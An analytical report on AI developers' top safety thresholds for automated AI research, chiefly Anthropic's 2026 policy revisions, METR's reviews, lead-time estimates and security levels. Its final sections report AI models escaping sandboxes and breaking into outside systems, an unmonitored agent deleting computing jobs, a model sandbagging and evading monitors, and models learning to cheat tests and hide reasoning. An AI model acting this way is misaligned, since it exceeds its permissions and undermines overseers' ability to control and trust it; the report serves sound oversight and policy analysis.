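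Competition makes matters worse in one of the simulations. Early investment keeps the tests accurate for a while, then spending falls and AI systems overtake the tests. The tests' error becomes large just after the threshold, when people may believe they understand the danger because the tests were accurate before.

This gives a developer with a final trigger a reason to keep running tests above it, even though no higher tier depends on them. Those tests would help reveal a crossing that the first tests missed, and they could justify moving the trigger.

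The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues concede that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests produce false alarms, and nobody has worked out the detection rates of an actual suite. The model also describes how testers discover what a system can do. Bova and colleagues leave the problem of establishing what a system cannot do to later work, although a policy that requires developers to rule out that a system has reached a threshold depends on solving it.

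### What the trigger should measure

A test of a single model can be a leading indicator, because the developer can run it before putting the model to work, whereas a measured rise in the pace of progress is a lagging indicator. The LessWrong post estimates how much progress would occur before OpenAI's threshold, as worded, is met. If "several months" means six, and progress runs at five times its 2024 pace throughout, the total is 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The post rounds this to about three years and says the true figure should be higher, since progress would probably keep accelerating past fivefold.

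The pace is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range, and the LessWrong author argues that with this much uncertainty, a fivefold acceleration over a few months might go undetected. METR's more direct study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A trigger set at a doubling would lie well inside that range.

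A faster pace of research also reflects a whole company's staff, computers and models, so it does not show which model needs better protection. But it can reveal research automation that tests of one model miss, such as thousands of agents speeding up work under human direction. Because a final trigger is meant to gain time, it should rely mainly on tests of a single model, with the pace of research as a backup. Letting either kind of evidence set off the trigger means fewer missed crossings but more false alarms.

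### Margins and the timing of tests

Developers can build in a safety margin by acting on the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. Whether the trigger goes off then depends on how good the tests are. Under this rule, Opus 4.5 would have set off a 16-hour trigger on METR's original suite, where its central estimate was 4.8 hours and the upper limit was more than 20. After METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the estimate rose to 5.3 hours but the upper limit fell to about 12, so the trigger would have stayed off. This gives developers a welcome incentive to pay for better tests.

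A 50% horizon needs some margin because it doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model will probably complete some tasks far above its horizon every time, possibly including the ones that matter.

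The margin must also cover growth between tests. If the horizon doubles every D days and the developer tests every n days, the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(n/D) between tests. With a doubling time of 105 days, that factor is 1.2 over a month and 3.3 over six months. A developer that tests twice a year and wants to act before the horizon reaches 16 hours therefore has to set its alarm at about five hours. Anthropic's older policy set its testing interval partly in effective compute, which adjusts automatically when a company trains larger models faster.

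Publication adds a further delay. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them 47 days later, on November 9. It publishes time horizons only for already public models, sometimes long after it starts measuring. A trigger tied to those published figures would not cover a model a company uses internally for its own research, so the testers need access as soon as internal use begins.

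### Who decides

The LessWrong author mainly demands that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, outside groups assessed the model's biology and cybersecurity capabilities and tested it for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. By the author's count, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator.

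A company can still make the final decision itself when outsiders test its models. METR assessed the later Mythos models under an unpaid agreement. It drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version. This is much better than having no outsider involved, but METR gave an opinion about the models' abilities, and Anthropic still determined what its own policy required.

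Bova and colleagues describe how, when a developer judges its own results, staff under a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. New tests designed to justify it can then contaminate the estimate. A final trigger is especially vulnerable to this because the most expensive measures depend on a single result. At a minimum, whoever declares that the threshold has been crossed should not be responsible for the product's release date.

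### A halt at two months

The LessWrong post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The author reasons that a good researcher working without AI needs about two months to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The author admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive, but cares more about having a concrete commitment.

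The criticisms of OpenAI's existing threshold are mostly sound. The framework has no test for a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and once an agent surpasses the best human researchers, there is little time to respond. The post also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but the company makes that last judgement itself.

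The proposed replacement is also hard to measure, because two working months is about 21 times the 16-hour limit of METR's older suite. That suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. As of its May 8 update, METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5. Its November suite has much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates. A two-month line is clearer than OpenAI's wording, but it lies beyond the last measurable threshold, so it can't serve as a final trigger. For a usable final trigger, OpenAI would have to act at the highest level that current tests can rule out and have the safeguards ready by the two-month line.

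It is also unclear whether two months is too late or too early. METR's horizon measures serial human labour, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. A company could greatly speed up its research by running thousands of agents with week-long horizons, before any of them reached two months. But the horizon is measured on software tasks with clear instructions, which are easier than writing an original paper. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's own work also held at a 50% success rate, a two-month (334-hour) horizon would amount to only about ten hours of real research.

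One reply to the post calls for stopping immediately, arguing that each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a later pause harder. It also warns against trusting companies and countries to pause in future. The author agrees that an immediate pause would be ideal but thinks a line in the future is more politically acceptable. This is a serious weakness in any distant trigger, which is easy to accept because no one has to give anything up yet.

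### How much lead time a 16-hour trigger gives

Lead time is the time between the trigger and when the safeguards are needed. Suppose a developer acts when the horizon reaches 16 hours and needs the safeguards by the time it reaches two working months, which is 334 hours at 167 working hours a month.

log₂(334 / 16) ≈ 4.4 doublings

4.4 doublings × 105 days ≈ 460 days

The LessWrong post assumes nearly the same doubling time, 3.5 months, but expresses hope for roughly two years. At that rate, going from 16 hours to two months takes only about 15 months, because METR counts working time. Counting the two months around the clock, as about 1,460 hours, would give roughly two years.

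The illustration assumes a doubling time of 105 days, which is not a figure METR has published. METR's January figures are 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161), and 89 days since 2024. The assumed growth is therefore slightly faster than the interval for the trend since 2023 allows, but slower than the trend since 2024. The table shows what each rate implies. It also includes a scenario of one doubling a month from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which warns against putting much confidence in that scenario. The starting points of 8.5 and 55 hours are the limits of METR's interval for Mythos Preview.

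| Doubling time | Lead time from 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours | Latest horizon for starting a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1,040 days | 860 days | 510 days | 92 hours |
| 131 days | 690 days | 570 days | 340 days | 48 hours |
| 105 days | 560 days | 460 days | 270 days | 30 hours |
| 89 days | 470 days | 390 days | 230 days | 19 hours |
| 30 days | 160 days | 130 days | 80 days | 4 minutes |

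If the safeguards take a year to install, a developer that starts when its model's measured horizon is 16 hours would finish with about 95 days to spare at the illustrative rate, and 25 days at METR's fastest published rate. But if the model's true horizon is already 55 hours, the safeguards would be about three months late even at the illustrative rate. If horizons doubled monthly, the developer would have had to start at a horizon of four minutes, roughly where METR places GPT-4. No trigger based on today's models could then give enough warning, and the developer would have to halt for nearly eight months to finish installing the safeguards.

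Errors in the human times would also change the lead time. The 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler calculated would lengthen or shorten it by about 126 days at the illustrative rate. The lead-time calculation also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the 460-day lead time would shrink to about 390 days.

Growth could be slower or faster than this. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. But Cotra guessed in March that horizons on METR's kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. At the illustrative rate, a horizon would grow from 100 hours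 to two months in only about 180 days. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

METR tested Mythos Preview in mid-March 2026, and 460 days later is June 2027. The limits of the interval give December 2026 and September 2027. Lifland and colleagues, using different methods, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The agreement is only loose, because a two-month software horizon is not the same as a superhuman researcher. But a developer that needs a year to prepare the safeguards and had not started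 by December 2026 could no longer rely on a 16-hour trigger for enough lead time, and would need to be willing to stop development until they were ready.

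## What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold in 2026

Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Since February it had defined the threshold in three ways and published two risk reports in which it judged that its models fell short. METR reviewed both judgements and spent eleven weeks studying research at the company, so there is an unusually detailed account of what happens when a developer has a top threshold but no reliable test for it.

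### Three definitions in five months

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anyone could study that past period, but Anthropic had to judge how fast AI would advance if it put the model to full use.

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the two alternative criteria that still apply. The threshold is met either by models that could replace all of the company's research staff or by a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which does not concern any particular model. Anthropic also replaced the historical baseline with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It called the April changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive.

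The new baseline also included cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from another cause, such as a chip shortage. In July, Anthropic added a second comparison to exclude these cases, using the fastest pace it had seen over an extended period.

| In force from | What the speed test considers | Baseline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | How much a model could speed up AI progress | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Nothing further |
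| April 2 | The pace of AI progress, observed or expected | The pace expected without significant AI help | The trend could lead to greater acceleration |
| July 8 | The pace of AI progress, observed or expected | Both that pace and the fastest extended pace seen without such help | The trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration |

Both July changes made the threshold harder to meet. METR later concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed it by a date one week after the changes took effect. Anthropic gave a good reason for the revision, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid crossing the threshold. Still, outsiders have less reason to trust a company's finding that it is below a threshold when the company has just raised that threshold.

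Because growth compounds, a modest error in estimating the pace leads to a large error in the result. In the policy's example baseline, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At 1.5 times that pace, it would grow 27-fold in a year, a third of the 81-fold growth that a doubling of the pace requires.

### The February report and its survey

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low because it considered Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to automate the company's research. Its tests gave little support for this view, because the model had saturated most of them. In one internal suite, the model scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6, a cutoff the suite's designer had set by judgement.

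Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6, given three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, would more likely than not be able to stand in for an entry-level researcher. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median estimate of 100%.

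The survey was weaker evidence than that summary suggested. METR obtained the questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. People who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer, though only the 1% estimate supports a rating of "very low". Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. One of the five never directly answered the original question.

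METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed these staff hard, but the company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's wording also favored answers that implied less risk, with a heading that referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument that a model unable to replace an entry-level researcher posed very little risk. METR pointed out that progress could speed up massively without AI fully replacing researchers, if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic has allowed for this since April, when it made acceleration a separate way to cross its threshold.

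METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, and because there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it became available only after release, which is too late for a developer that must decide, before using a model, whether to apply safeguards.

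Anthropic had also looked for signs of acceleration. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. In a later analysis, METR dated a near-doubling of the pace to October 2025. If METR is right, the acceleration began about four months before Anthropic published its February report, and the company's main monitoring method had not yet detected it.

### A factor just below two

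The second report appeared on August 14 and covered models in use on July 15. One of them, "Model 2", was unreleased and more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly.

Anthropic told the public that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, but it was more equivocal in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"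 would have been more informative.

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But on Anthropic's example baseline, a pace of 1.97 would multiply effective compute by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. Readers learned that the estimate was below the threshold, but not that it was almost there.

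METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, twelve weeks after the report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

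Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to rule a threshold out or treat the model as having crossed it, so a "plausible" crossing would have counted. Under the 2026 text, Anthropic considers the threshold met only if it determines that the model has crossed it. The evidence in July would therefore have triggered safeguards under the old policy, but the new one left the company free to carry on as before. This change in the burden of proof probably affected the outcome more than either revision of the speed test.

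### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's separate study of acceleration ran from August 12 to October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held roughly 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

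The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was a rough doubling for well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3.

The estimate depends heavily on the method used to analyse the scores. The table converts several of METR's figures into yearly growth in effective compute, using the ninefold baseline from Anthropic's policy. That baseline is only an example, so the right-hand column shows how much the estimates differ, not Anthropic's actual growth in effective compute.

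| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier | Growth in effective compute in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 | 11 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 22 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 65 times |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81 times |
| Highest result from other ways of analysing the scores | 2.9 | 585 times |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with a doubling of the pace. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the later rise only corrects for low starting scores. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation weakens the case for a doubling.

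Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. That argument is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. An evaluator without access to them could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

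*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic had reached a similar view in August. It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

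Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with most of the other key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would help competitors do the same. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for the share due to AI, on which the threshold partly depends.

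### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

Cotra, who did not work on METR's study and read only the redacted public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Progress was about twice as fast as before, and METR thought AI was probably the main reason. On her reading, these findings met the policy's two conditions.

She also argued that a doubling was a bigger event than it sounded, because she estimated that it implied AI had made researchers roughly ten times as fast. A tenfold gain is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, rather than a team of ten, and the extra time applies to reading and talking as well as writing code.

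Cotra's reasoning can be run in the opposite direction, to see what pace a given gain in researchers' speed would produce. If computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress in a normal year, and labour and experiments matter equally in improving algorithms, then a gain of L gives an overall pace of

(1 + √L) / 2

The first term is progress from computing power, which stays at its usual rate. This simple version leaves out Cotra's allowance for easy ideas running out sooner.

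| Gain in researchers' speed | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

Other estimates of the gain are lower or much less definite. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, described even a fourfold gain at Anthropic as very unlikely at the time. In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

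On these assumptions, a gain of two to four times would not produce a doubling. Either AI's contribution grew enormously between spring and autumn, the model of how research works is wrong, or something other than AI explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks. Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain, which supports the first explanation, but in METR's experience people judge such gains poorly.

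The July wording gives a further reason to doubt that the doubling had already happened. It requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest earlier pace and also twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so a doubled pace falls short of the 2.4 times needed to meet the second condition. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one, which is twice the 1.33 times expected without AI. That is near the top of METR's range.

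This calculation is no more authoritative than Cotra's, because METR's 80% is a guess and Anthropic has not specified how to estimate the pace it would expect without AI. Two careful people can therefore apply the same wording to the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its most important threshold. If one extends the old trend and the other includes the other causes of the speed-up, only the first will get Cotra's answer.

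Cotra worried more about what would follow if faster research produced better models, which then sped up research again. A simple extrapolation of that loop leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive, and it holds only if each gain keeps leading to the next without meeting a new bottleneck.

### What Anthropic told investors

The determination came in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

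On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers. The card is consistent with the filing because the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the pace of progress at the company, and because since April Anthropic has been able to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

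Using a forecast is sensible because a rise in the pace can be measured only after it has begun. The speed-up was already under way at the start of the year that METR's study covered. A company that waited to declare a full doubling until it had observed one with high confidence would probably not finish a year's worth of work on safeguards in time.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also stopped METR from publishing some material, including its forecasts for future models. Informed outsiders have not predicted the pace well. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

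The filing came 118 days after July 15, the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. At double speed, those 118 days would bring as much progress as 236 normal days. The policy's example baseline has effective compute growing ninefold a year, which is about fourfold in 236 days (9^(236/365) ≈ 4.1). A fourfold increase once required Anthropic to run a complete new round of tests. If the July models had crossed the company's highest threshold, Anthropic took 118 days to disclose it.

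### What the policy required next

Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it met the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead attaches a few narrower duties to the threshold, most of them with further conditions.

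| Duty | Further condition | What Anthropic decides |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a full outside review of a risk report | The report covers a model past the threshold, and redactions prevent readers from judging the risk | Whether any model is past the threshold and how much the redactions matter |
| Delay development until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Whether it has a significant lead and whether the argument is strong |
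| Match competitors' overall protection, delaying if necessary | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk | How the competitors' protection compares with its own |

The outside review is the most concrete of these. Anthropic would have to give reviewers the report with only legally necessary redactions and ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers could not have a financial interest in the company, but could criticize it publicly as long as they kept confidential information secret.

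But Anthropic wrote this duty for models, and it did not name one in its November determination. A report must cover a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through its expected pace of progress, it can argue that no current model is highly capable and that no review is required yet. The April change let Anthropic act on a forecast but left this gap in the review requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can close the gap by requesting a review regardless of what Anthropic concludes about its models.

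The duty to delay also covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop, but it is unlikely to apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close. By mid-November, OpenAI had already put GPT-6.2 Astra one level below its own top threshold for self-improvement.

Anthropic also has plans for models at this level, including research into stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and more thorough alignment checks. It sets out the details in a roadmap, where it describes them as public goals and not hard commitments. It recommends the more demanding safeguards for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

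Some obligations would have applied anyway. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the matching standard of protection and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than any model it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the protections are adequate. They need approval from the board and the Trust if they justify going ahead largely by comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other developers.

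### Anthropic's account and its critics

Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied, and that more reports would follow. It warned that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no person or group can readily understand and control them. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report.

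Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed its highest safety threshold in 2026 through a prospectus, which is a strange place to learn this. Investors can sue over a material risk that a prospectus omits, so the company had a strong legal reason to disclose the crossing there promptly. Its safety policy created no comparable pressure, because it requires an explanation in the next regular risk report, which could come as late as mid-February 2027.

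Critics have focused on the missing evidence. Brinsa complains that the public received only the conclusion. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation, but wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. If Congress kept the material confidential, a subpoena could address Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, which was to protect its methods from competitors.

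Mowshowitz also thinks METR's findings should not have surprised so many people. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning for some time that research was accelerating, and he thinks outsiders should have given those warnings more weight. His argument has some merit, since the companies had the internal data. But a safety policy is supposed to save the public from having to decide which of a company's warnings to believe, and Anthropic has not yet published a forecast that would let anyone check the warning about acceleration.

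## What the strongest safeguards are and whether they exist

A final trigger protects people only if the developer has strong safeguards to apply when it goes off. No developer has published a complete list of them. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry and OpenAI's response to Astra suggest one would include protection against theft by leading states, limits on the company's own staff, monitoring of AI systems inside the company, evidence about a model's goals, limits on release, and a halt to development. By late 2026, developers had limited some releases and halted some training, but none could protect a model from a leading state determined to steal it.

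### Theft by states

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its refusals.

The usual scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that RAND identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer and defined five security levels. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal groups and many insiders. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading cyber powers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions". Such attackers have the resources of a state and expertise years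 ahead of anything public.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 matters especially for AI research automation, because a state that makes only routine attempts to steal a chatbot might make stealing an automated AI researcher a top priority. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at this threshold, yet it also wants developers to show that they are safe from groups backed by top-tier states. It explains that security should match the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, since members of such a regime would not need to guard against theft by each other. No such regime yet covers the leading states, so SL4 looks too low for now.

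No developer appears to meet even SL4. In June 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier AI companies broadly equivalent to SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of Anthropic's report of that name, notes that the company's protections cover criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those last two groups. It also expects this protection to get harder, because it keeps adding data centers and attackers also benefit from better AI.

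Estimates of how long SL5 would take are rough. The Security Level 5 Task Force (2026), a nonprofit effort across the industry, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 "in the coming years" and to activate it within six months of deciding to, provided they have already done the slow preparation. Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks, one of the main ways to keep out state attackers, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security. The prototype mainly tested how much productivity the company would lose, and it did not include matching physical security.

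Companies also have too little reason to pay for this. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national program to reach that level, argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and that whoever spends first is at a competitive disadvantage. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows companies' safety practices, adds that outsiders cannot see how secure a company is, so each company will suspect its competitors of cutting corners. It argues that most of the benefit of security comes only at SL5, which companies "aren't really planning to do". Anthropic's prototype partly answers that criticism, but the company's public roadmap has no date for SL5.

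### Insiders and unwatched agents

Protection from outsiders does little against an employee who already has access. Staff often use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and a few could modify a model. Anthropic therefore recommends that, at the automated research threshold, controls apply to everyone, including the chief executive. This recommendation is sensible because whoever directs a company's thousands of automated researchers would have unusual power.

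Anthropic has taken some steps towards this by requiring two people to approve access to weights and reducing the number of accounts with standing access. But in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger in automated research was sabotage by the AI.

AI agents are insiders too. Staff can use monitoring to record what agents do, check for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to avoid controls, and intervene. Anthropic's monitoring covered only part of its internal AI use in August. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff learned of it only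 from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

Both companies also missed more serious events. During a test in July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 141,006 test runs in which the models had unintended internet access, and asks why anyone should expect the company to notice the next problem.

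Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. OpenAI went further in some respects. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that must cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This safeguard exists and is in daily use, but OpenAI extended it this far only after the break-in.

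### Evidence about a model's goals

Monitoring can stop a bad action, but a developer also needs to know what a model is likely to attempt when it has the chance. Developers look for evidence of this by tempting models to misbehave, reading their written reasoning, and studying their internal workings.

OpenAI built one such test from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems open to attack, so that a model could cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the company's internal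 monitors. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests that included such instructions, and it saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But written reasoning is one of the main sources of evidence about a model's goals, and it is less reliable in Astra even though the model's behavior has improved.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to training. Tasks that a model can pass by cheating teach it to cheat, and by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, which can teach a model to hide that reasoning. Later, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In hacking simulations,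 that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly.

The experiment is good evidence about one cause of dangerous goals, and developers can test their detection methods on it. But it doesn't show how much evidence they would need to trust a model with most of a company's research.

### Limits on release

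Developers already limit who can use their strongest models. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, while the public gets Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more filters to block dangerous requests. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 at all.

Such limits reduce misuse by outsiders but offer little protection from automated research, because that work happens inside the company. Model 2, which the public cannot use, is also the model best able to help build its successor. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

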